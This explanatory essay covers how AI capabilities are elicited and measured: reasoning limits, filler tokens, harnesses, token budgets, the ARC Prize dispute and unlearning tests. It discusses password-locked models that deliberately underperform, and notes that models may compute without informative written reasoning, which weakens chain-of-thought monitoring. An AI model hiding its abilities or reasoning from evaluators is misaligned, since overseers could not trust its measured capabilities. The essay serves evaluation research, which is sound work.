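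The theorem that transformers without written steps stay within TC⁰ relies on no unproved conjecture about complexity, but it assumes that their numerical precision grows only as the logarithm of the input length. The conclusion that they cannot solve the cups problem also requires assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth can grow as log *n*. If TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NL, they cannot determine whether a map of one-way streets has a route between two points, and if it is smaller than P, they cannot solve certain systems of linear equations. A proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would also establish the other two assumptions, because NL and P both contain NC¹.

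These assumptions are standard, but they appear to remain unproved in early December 2026, despite rapid progress in the field. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. The better-known P versus NP question is also open, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), but Merrill and Sabharwal's results do not depend on it.

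Later work has not changed the overall picture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰, and that unlimited written reasoning lets them simulate any Turing machine. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result in which written steps let a network with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

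This theory concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't apply directly to a benchmark. A model with many layers might follow a short list of shuffles without writing anything. School word problems take only a few steps, so the theory doesn't establish that Kojima and colleagues' model was unable to solve them without written steps. It also doesn't show that training will find weights that use the written steps well. The constructions used to prove what transformers can do also rely on idealised attention and a slightly modified architecture.

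### Dots instead of reasoning

A written reasoning step gives the model useful content and more computation, since the model computes another set of activations for every extra token. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) separated these effects by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots. The dots contain no information about the problem, so any gain must come from the extra computation.

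The researchers trained small transformers, with 34 million weights and four layers, on a puzzle called 3SUM. In its simplest form, the task is to decide whether any three digits in a list add up to a number ending in zero. In the main experiment, each item had three digits, and the sums had to end in zero in all three positions. With six items, the models learned the puzzle with or without dots before the answer. With 12 items, models that used dots got 100%, while models that answered immediately got 66%, close to guessing, even though they were trained for five times as long.

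In an easier puzzle about matching pairs, the model learns only at the end how the input has been disguised. The filler was the input repeated with dots in between. The best scores were 78.7% for an immediate answer, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written reasoning, so filler provided about 90% of the improvement that written reasoning did.

Dots can help because the model can use each dot's position to check a different pair of items. The next layer can look for a third item that completes each pair, and the final token can collect the results. To test whether this was happening, the researchers froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On an easier version that needed no dots, accuracy reached 100% with only 2% of them, so the retrained layer was probably not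 solving the harder puzzle by itself.

But the dots only allow more work in parallel. Because every dot is the same, the model can't use one to pass an intermediate result back to the bottom layer, as it can with a written number. Transformers with a polynomial number of dots therefore remain within TC⁰, and dots should not help them follow an unlimited number of shuffles.

The models also had to learn to use the dots. Those trained only on sequences with dots stayed at about 71% on a version with 14 items. Adding written reasoning to the training data worked when the reasoning divided the puzzle into independent parts. It failed in eight of nine runs when each step depended on earlier ones, which is how people usually reason. The dots gave the model room at test time to use a method it had learned in training.

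When Pfau and colleagues wrote, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 got no benefit from filler on ordinary benchmarks, but newer models do get some. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two large open models with prompts whose solved examples also contained filler. On a task that required adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and filler made of counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step task about the positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 61% to 70%. Filler helped only when it came after the question, so the gains didn't come from a longer prompt alone.

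These gains are good evidence that an immediate answer understates a model's ability, because the tester gave the model no information about the task. They are much smaller than the gains written reasoning can produce on arithmetic. The comparison is rough, since the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that the content of the reasoning steps usually matters too.

### Pencil and paper

Most people who can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper can't do it in their heads. A pencil lets them use a method they already know, and it wouldn't help someone who had never learned one. By the same reasoning, a model that solves a problem by writing out its working already had the ability to solve it. Its weights produced every step, and the tester only gave it room to write them down. Writing a story also takes many tokens, and we still count it as something a model can do.

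The counterargument is that the answer may not have been in the model until it wrote the steps. In Gekhman and colleagues' example, a probe found signs of the right bus manufacturer in the activations of a model that never named it. But if a problem needs more dependent steps than a model's layers can perform, no probe will find the answer before the model starts writing, unless the probe works it out itself. In that case, the model had a procedure for reaching the answer rather than an answer it failed to express. Likewise, a person who can multiply on paper has no hidden ability to do the same calculation instantly.

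The comparison to a person working on paper is imperfect. Paper mainly helps people remember intermediate results, and a person without it can still take longer to think. A transformer that must answer at once cannot, so the restriction is more like making a person say the first number that comes to mind. A language model also normally works by writing, so it is odd to treat its written steps as an outside tool like a calculator.

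On balance, written reasoning reveals an ability when the model chooses and carries out the steps itself. This shows that the model can solve the problem when it has room to write, though it may still be unable to solve it without writing. If the tester's prompt contains the method, or the tester corrects the steps, part of the credit belongs to the tester. Worked examples are a mixed case, because they may teach a method or only show that the tester wants one written out. Min and colleagues cite a study in which explanations taken from unrelated examples hurt performance considerably, while explanations with wrong equations did less harm than expected. A worked example may therefore show the model what kind of reasoning is required even if some of its details are wrong.

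A model's abilities with and without written reasoning are both worth measuring. A developer who wants to know what a model can achieve should let it reason in writing. A developer who relies on reading the model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour also needs to know what it can work out without writing anything informative. A test that forces an immediate answer may underestimate this, since some models can do more when they first produce a row of dots.

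## Tools and the software around a model

A model only produces text, even when it writes out its reasoning. To fix a bug in a large program, it also has to open files, run the code and see what went wrong. For this it depends on its harness, the software around the model, which some researchers call a scaffold. A new harness can change both the tools a model has and how much of its earlier work it can see.

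### What happens inside the loop

A coding agent that is fixing a bug typically works like this:

1. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the bug, a list of tools and a record of the work so far.
2. The model replies, usually with some reasoning and a request, such as to run the program's tests.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the record. If the tool fails, it may try again or send the model an error message.
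4. If the record gets too long for the model's input, the harness deletes the oldest part or has the model summarise it, which is called compaction.
5. The harness may check a proposed answer, for example by running tests on it or having other copies of the model rate it.
6. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*. At each step, *C* turns the current state *s* (the history, files and remaining budget) into the text the model sees. The model picks an action *a* with probability π(*a* | *C*(*s*)). *U* carries out the action and updates the state, and *T* determines whether to stop.

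The model therefore influences the result only by choosing actions, based only on what *C* shows it. Even a test with one question and one reply fits the definition, because *C* passes on the question and *T* stops after the first answer. A tester can make the harness very simple but can't score a model without one.

Harnesses carry out these steps in very different ways. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, describes several harnesses (METR, 2026). In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, is a simple loop with much more elaborate instructions, and the model can start helpers to search files or plan.

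### How far one model's score moves

To find out how much the harness matters, researchers need to run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. Public leaderboards rarely include such comparisons. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. Across all runs, models seemed to account for 53% of the variation in ability and harnesses for 38%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data could hardly separate their effects. Bulut then narrowed the analysis to 35 runs, in which every model was run in at least two harnesses and every harness was used with at least two models. In this subset, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. These estimates are still imprecise, and the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere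 from 2% to 39%.

Other crossed studies also found that the model accounted for more of the variation than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in two harnesses each on 54 benchmarks, and the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. *MedicalHarness* crossed five models with five harnesses on medical tasks, and the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

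*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness often matters more than the model, but limits this claim to long tasks and leading models of similar ability. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it was run in Claude Code instead. This is compatible with Bulut's result, because the share attributed to the model or the harness depends on which models and harnesses a study includes. Adding a few weak models raises the model's share even if the harnesses stay the same.

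An analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that harnesses explained more than models across a range of benchmarks, after adjusting for cost. But most of those harnesses were used on only one benchmark, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that such data can't show whether a harness helps in general or only on that benchmark.

A developer's own harness isn't always better, either. METR compared its harness with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and found no significant difference, although *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's is almost certainly worse. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a smaller comparison by Vats and Golev, found that switching harness changed a model's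 pass rate by at most 8 points but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, changing the harness usually affected how often a model delivered an answer more than how well it did on the questions it answered in every harness. A small Gemma model scored 49% in one harness and 77% in another at finding facts in long patient histories. On complicated data tasks, it scored about 1% or less in at least four of the five harnesses. A better harness can help a model finish work it is able to do, but here it didn't help with work that was too hard for the model.

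### Longer runs and second chances

A harness also limits how long a model can work. Raising the limit gives the model no information about the task, so if the score rises, the old limit was probably cutting the model off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

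A larger token budget can greatly raise estimates of what a model can do. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds at it 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI has used the lower limit, even though it understates what models can do, because without it the models succeed too often to calculate a horizon.

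McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks in one simple harness, with much larger budgets than usual:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
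| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks aren't surprising, since their budgets less than doubled. The HealthBench result is more informative, because a budget about 600 times larger hardly changed the score. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems.

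Longer thinking explains only part of these gains. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and on every benchmark except HealthBench the attempt counted as solved if any answer was right. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback from the harness on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it, so much of the larger gain depended on information that the harness supplied. As with repeated sampling, such help should count only if it will be available outside the test, which it usually isn't for expert questions. Even the 9.3 points include some outside help, because a right answer earns credit even if the model later abandoned it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

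Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Every model had the same harness and limits, so the difference must come from the models.

### The ARC Prize dispute

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, makes puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two ordinary people solved each puzzle. ARC Prize gives a model each puzzle, and the model returns an answer grid without using tools or an agent harness. Anyone who builds a harness for these puzzles can submit it to a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize restricts to general-purpose systems.

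ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. When it came out in March 2026, the best official score was 0.5%. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), excluded special harnesses from the official leaderboard on the grounds that scores achieved with them measure their designers' intelligence. To illustrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

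The paper also describes a less extreme case. Researchers built harnesses for three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on the game BP35. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to games their builders haven't seen. The example only partly supports that conclusion, because neither game was one of the three and the harness still worked on one of them. It does show that Opus could read the games and send moves without a harness, but lacked a strategy, which the harness helped supply.

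OpenAI objected that ARC's own harness also distorted the results. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the history when it got too long. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

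A model can triple its ARC-AGI-3 score without completing more levels. The benchmark compares the number of moves a model needs with the number a person needs and squares the ratio, so using about 42% fewer moves on the same levels is enough. But efficiency alone doesn't explain the change in one game, where Sol completed all six levels and no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

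Neither setting contains information about the games, and both are available to every OpenAI customer. Noqta reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, allows general settings available to all users but rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes two scores. One comes from its standard harness, which is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's own methods for keeping reasoning and summarising.

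The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter, both at maximum reasoning effort. Across effort settings, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but never fell below 96.7% in the adapter. The most natural explanation is that Astra could already learn the games, but the standard harness kept making it lose what it had learned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's best score of 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The right comparison is between their scores in that harness, 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

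Some harnesses are hard to place on either side of Chollet's line. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with basic tools for searching files and running code. Its harness also turns each game board into text and saves it to a file. That code is specific to ARC-AGI-3 but contains no advice about how to play.

### Who should get the credit

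One position is that only the model deserves credit, and testers should use as little harness as possible. This makes models easy to compare, but the boundary between model and harness keeps moving. The ARC-AGI-3 paper notes that outsiders first added chain of thought to a model, and developers later built it in. Commercial models may also use tools that testers can't see.

Another position credits the whole system. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known philosophical argument for something like this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for Inga, so the notebook is part of his mind, and he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before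 he looked.

They limit this claim to objects that are used the way Otto uses his notebook, which he always has with him, can use easily and trusts automatically. They also suggest, less firmly, that the information should be there because he accepted it earlier. The notes that Astra writes for itself during a game fit this description fairly well. A strategy that an engineer wrote into a harness before the model saw the game fits much less well, because it is more like a notebook that someone else filled in.

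The main objection, from Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that being coupled to a thinker doesn't make an object part of the thinker. They joke that otherwise a pencil would think that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician was holding it. Clark replies that the question is whether the person and the pencil together form a single thinking system, and that nobody thinks the pencil does arithmetic by itself.

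Testers don't need to settle whether a tool is part of a model's mind. A model with a calculator has a wide ability to multiply either way, and a company deciding whether to use an agent mostly cares about what the whole system can do. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their argument doesn't show how much the model contributed. Otto's notebook may be part of his mind, but he would still lose the address if someone swapped the notebook for a blank one.

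A third position, close to Chollet's, is to credit the model with what it does in any harness that contains no knowledge of the task. This position seems best for deciding whether a test revealed an ability. Memory, a larger budget and a way to run code let a model use its own methods, while a strategy guide or an answer key supplies the method. But knowledge of the task can be hidden in ordinary-looking choices, such as which tools to include or how to describe a game board.

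### Swapping in a weaker model

A tester can look for such hidden help by putting a weaker model in the same harness. Suppose a strong model scores 20% in a minimal harness and 70% in an elaborate one, and a weak model starts at 5%. Here are two possible results for the weak model:

| | Minimal harness | Elaborate harness | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 20% | 70% | 50 | 2.2 |
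| Weak model, small gain | 5% | 10% | 5 | 0.7 |
| Weak model, large gain | 5% | 60% | 55 | 3.3 |

If the weak model reaches only 10%, the harness can't contain most of the solution in a form that any model could use, and it probably lets the strong model use something the weak one lacks. If the weak model reaches 60%, the harness probably contains most of the solution, as ARC Prize's replay harness does.

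How to interpret results in between depends on the scale. The elaborate harness multiplies the strong model's odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by about nine. If it did the same for the weak model, that model would go from 5% to 33%, a gain of 28 points compared with 50 for the strong model. But in log-odds, the scale that Bulut uses, the harness would have helped both models equally.

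A large gain for both models can mislead, because the minimal harness might have been holding both of them back, for example by deleting their notes. To check this, the tester can add a player that picks moves at random. A replay harness would raise even that player's score to 100%, but better memory would not help it. ARC Prize accepted a level only if random play would win it no more than once in 10,000 tries, so a high score for the random player could only come from the harness.

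A small gain for the weak model is also ambiguous, because the harness may contain help that only a strong model can use. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a comparison on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In three harnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task. In a fourth, which added worked examples, it won by three. The difference is too small to prove much, but it could mean that the harness brought out an ability in Sonnet, or that Sonnet was better at learning from the examples. The same paper cites a report that the example file for another part of τ-bench, on airline bookings, overlaps with the test questions. If a strong model copied leaked answers better than a weak one, the crossed experiment would make copying look like a hidden ability.

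The experiment also can't show how the strong model came to work so well in a particular harness. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code, in which case some of the performance that seems to come from the harness would come from the model's weights. Removing parts of a harness can at least show which ones matter. Wang and colleagues built a harness that let them switch off summarising, planning or direct access to tools, one at a time. Hiding the tools behind a search function, which was meant to save space in the model's input, sometimes used more tokens or made the answers less accurate.

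## Fine-tuning as a test: abilities known to be hidden, removed or absent

Fine-tuning is the strongest common way to bring out an ability, but it is also the normal way to teach one, so a higher score afterwards could come from either. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples gave a model reasoning scores that matched those of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The work's preferred explanation is that the pretrained weights already contained the ability, and the examples only taught the model to write out its reasoning. That is plausible, but nobody had an independent record of which abilities the weights contained beforehand.

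Researchers can get such a record by building the model themselves. They hide an ability, try to remove it, or leave it out of the training data, then see how the model responds to fine-tuning. Physicists similarly calibrated gravitational-wave detectors by feeding in artificial pulses.

### Abilities behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters wrote good programs with the password and otherwise imitated the poor programs of the smaller Pythia-1B. The researchers then tried to restore the good performance without the password.

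By one definition, a model has a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. The locked model's password contains nothing about programming, so the model could already program in this sense before anyone tried to unlock it.

The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On all except MMLU, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

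One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program. The experiment includes a rough comparison, because the researchers had also fine-tuned Pythia-1B on the strong model's programs, and it still wrote poor ones. But Pythia-1B is smaller, so it might have learned less from the same training.

Demonstrations from a different subject provide better evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both mathematics and coding, then fine-tuned it on 512 demonstrations from only one of them. This usually restored the other as well, even when each had its own password. A model can't learn C++ from solutions to mathematics problems, so the training must have removed an obstacle that the two subjects shared. Recovery was less consistent on MMLU, where it depended on the subject of the demonstrations.

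Weak demonstrations worked less well. When they came from Llama 7B, an older and less capable model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they got. Correct demonstrations could also fail to restore that performance. Training on reference explanations of faulty programs left a large gap, while training on explanations written by the strong version of the same model closed it almost completely. Fine-tuning may therefore underestimate a model that is more capable than the source of its demonstrations, or that would solve the task differently. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which makes a low score less reassuring.

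The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes. It did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because Pythia-1B solved so few problems that there were few correct answers to reward.

It is still unclear why fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the scores on two of the four tasks. The result means that a gain from fine-tuning need not come from anything useful in the examples.

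Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They tested ordinary password-locked models and models that were harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds, while steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the harder-to-unlock models. They recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the necessary access, which makes it more important to know when fine-tuning teaches a new ability rather than revealing a hidden one.

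### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without damaging the rest. When an unlearned model fails a test, the method may have removed the knowledge or only masked it. Researchers often check by retraining the model on the removed material and seeing how quickly its score recovers, but this is a poor test, because any model would eventually learn the material again.

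Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this problem:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, for instance, doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, chosen at random.
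4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If the model can now give Pac-Man's release date, it can't have learned the date from the retraining, so the date must still have been in its weights. The retraining only reversed a general tendency not to give such answers.

The idea behind the test is that complete removal should leave no trace of which answer was true. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had really lost the date should have the same weights on average. In symbols, if *Y* is the true answer, *θ* the original weights and *U* the unlearning method, complete removal means that

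I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Deeb and Roger can't calculate this directly, so they use the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

They mainly used Llama 3 8B, which they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. Three of their datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of historical events, MMLU questions, and questions about biology and cybersecurity. They tried three unlearning methods. One lowered the probability of the facts, another disrupted the model's activations on relevant text, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. When unlearning did little damage to other knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case.

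The questions had four options, so a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, that would be a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, so the model would keep just over four-fifths of the original's margin above guessing. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived, though perhaps not all of it.

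The fourth dataset consisted of random birth years for made-up people, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. They could therefore use a model that had never seen any of the birth years as a control. After training on four-fifths of them, the control model got at most 31.2% of the rest right, not much better than guessing. This shows that retraining on some birth years teaches a model very little about the others.

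After retraining, the recovery rate for the birthdays was below 35% for two of the three methods, but high for the method that disrupts activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining had recovered the birthdays. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and a few people turned out to be listed twice with different birthdays. Replacing them changed the result.

Failure to recover the facts doesn't prove that they are gone. Deeb and Roger note that retraining might fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network. To check their test against selective hiding, they built a model that hid some people's birthdays and not others. They kept the knowledge in the first half of the model's layers and trained only the second half to hide it. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, about the same as on the birthdays the model had never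 hidden.

The design works less well for skills because skills are general. Retraining a model on four-fifths of a set of programming problems teaches it programming, which also helps with the remaining fifth. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from their cybersecurity data for this reason, and say their method doesn't cover abilities such as coding.

### Comparing a model with a twin that never learned

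A tester who can't stop fine-tuning from teaching a skill can measure how much it teaches. This requires a second model with the same design, whose developers left the skill out of its training. If both models get the same fine-tuning and the model being tested learns much faster, it probably already had some of the skill.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built such pairs in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In one pair, one small model learned all four arithmetic operations and the other learned only addition and subtraction. In another pair, one model learned English and Korean and the other only English. The researchers then trained the more capable model of each pair to copy the other's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on multiplication, division or Korean.

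When the researchers fine-tuned both models on the missing skill, the model that once had the skill learned it much faster than its twin did. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the twin, and it learned the skill about as slowly as the twin did. Copying the twin's behaviour therefore doesn't make a model learn fast, and the first model's faster learning must have come from something that survived in its weights.

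The faster model may have kept only useful parts of the skill, such as a way of representing Korean words, and had to relearn the rest. It seems fairer to describe its progress as partly elicitation and partly teaching than as only one of them.

Retraining can sometimes restore an ability without using the missing material. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn particular pictures, which reduced accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the other pictures brought accuracy on the unlearned ones back to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the unlearned pictures stayed at 50%, so the gain was not ordinary generalisation from the rest of the data.

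O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, using language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed documents related to dangerous biology from the pretraining data of some models. They trained another model on all the data, then suppressed its knowledge of the topic with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. All of these models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers then fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned, but the scores of the models trained on the filtered data didn't change.

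The filtered models learned slowly even when fine-tuned directly on relevant scientific papers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas earlier safeguards had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. Although the models lacked information about the topic, they could still use it to answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

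Building a twin is possible with small models but rarely with large ones. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls comparison with a model retrained from scratch the gold standard, but says this is too expensive to be feasible for modern language models. Researchers have looked for substitute measures inside the model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored how accessible supposedly removed knowledge was before any retraining to recover it. Models with higher scores recovered the knowledge in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70, but the scores couldn't be used to identify which facts would return.

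### When the test itself teaches

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many of these tests put information into the model and then treat it as evidence that unlearning failed. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on questions about fictional authors whom researchers had invented after its release. Its accuracy on questions about other fictional authors rose significantly. The model couldn't have known anything about these people, so the questions must have contained patterns that helped it guess. Testers who hold out some of the facts therefore also need to check a model that never learned any of them, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays.

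O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to make the models more ignorant, but it often raised their scores. They suspect that the false text made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the test. The original four-option benchmark did have shortcuts, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some shortcuts may have remained.

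The measured recovery also depends on how the tester reads the answer. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to return to their original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. But the recovery was much weaker when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, particularly for one unlearning method. Fine-tuning may have restored the ability to pick the right letter without restoring the ability to state the fact.

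They recommend that testers add as little information as possible and report how much they added. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't undermine every finding of hidden knowledge. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model that had supposedly unlearned dangerous biology scored 29.9%. It was then fine-tuned on only five examples from the data it was meant to keep, too few to contain hundreds of answers, and scored 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also restored nearly all of the lost performance by training on unrelated data.

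In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on examples with a similar sentence structure brought back more forgotten content than fine-tuning on examples about the same topic. With one unlearning method, same-topic examples recovered nothing even after many steps, while similarly structured ones restored the missing words after a few. A sentence's structure can't supply a missing name, so this looks like elicitation.

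Fine-tuning can also fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some unlearned models recovered little because the unlearning had badly damaged their general behaviour. Others that had kept their general abilities regained 27 to 30 points of accuracy. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a kind of handwritten digit relearned it more slowly than a matching generator that had never seen it, while generators that had unlearned certain faces relearned them faster than a matching one that had never seen them. The slower relearning suggests that the unlearning had added an obstacle or done some damage. A tester should therefore check that a model can still learn other things before concluding that an ability is absent.

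### Whether built cases resemble natural ones

An ability that researchers hide on purpose may be unusually easy to find. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to perform very well with the password, so the good behaviour may have remained easy to elicit. The rule for hiding it was also simple, whereas a natural obstacle might depend on the context in more complicated ways. If a model never produces a good answer by chance, reinforcement learning also has no success to reinforce.

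They tested one of these worries with small models that applied a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the full task first and the password rule later. Others learned both together from the start and took two to four times as many examples to unlock. The total was still small, but habits that a model acquires throughout pretraining may be harder to reverse than the main experiments suggest.

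Deeb and Roger's results raise a similar concern about knowledge. Two unlearning methods seemed to remove most of the birthdays the model had learned in fine-tuning but left most of its pretrained facts recoverable. Recently added knowledge may be easier to erase, just as recently added obstacles are easier to undo. Experiments that add knowledge or obstacles late in training could therefore mislead researchers about how a model behaves when it has had them since pretraining.

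In natural cases, an ability may also fall between hidden and absent, when a model has part of a fact and the fine-tuning examples supply the rest. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned models on pairs of medical terms and their identifiers, and found that how quickly a model learned a pair depended partly on what it already knew about that pair. The paper suggests, with the caveat that this is somewhat speculative, that fine-tuning often strengthens a weak association instead of creating a new one.

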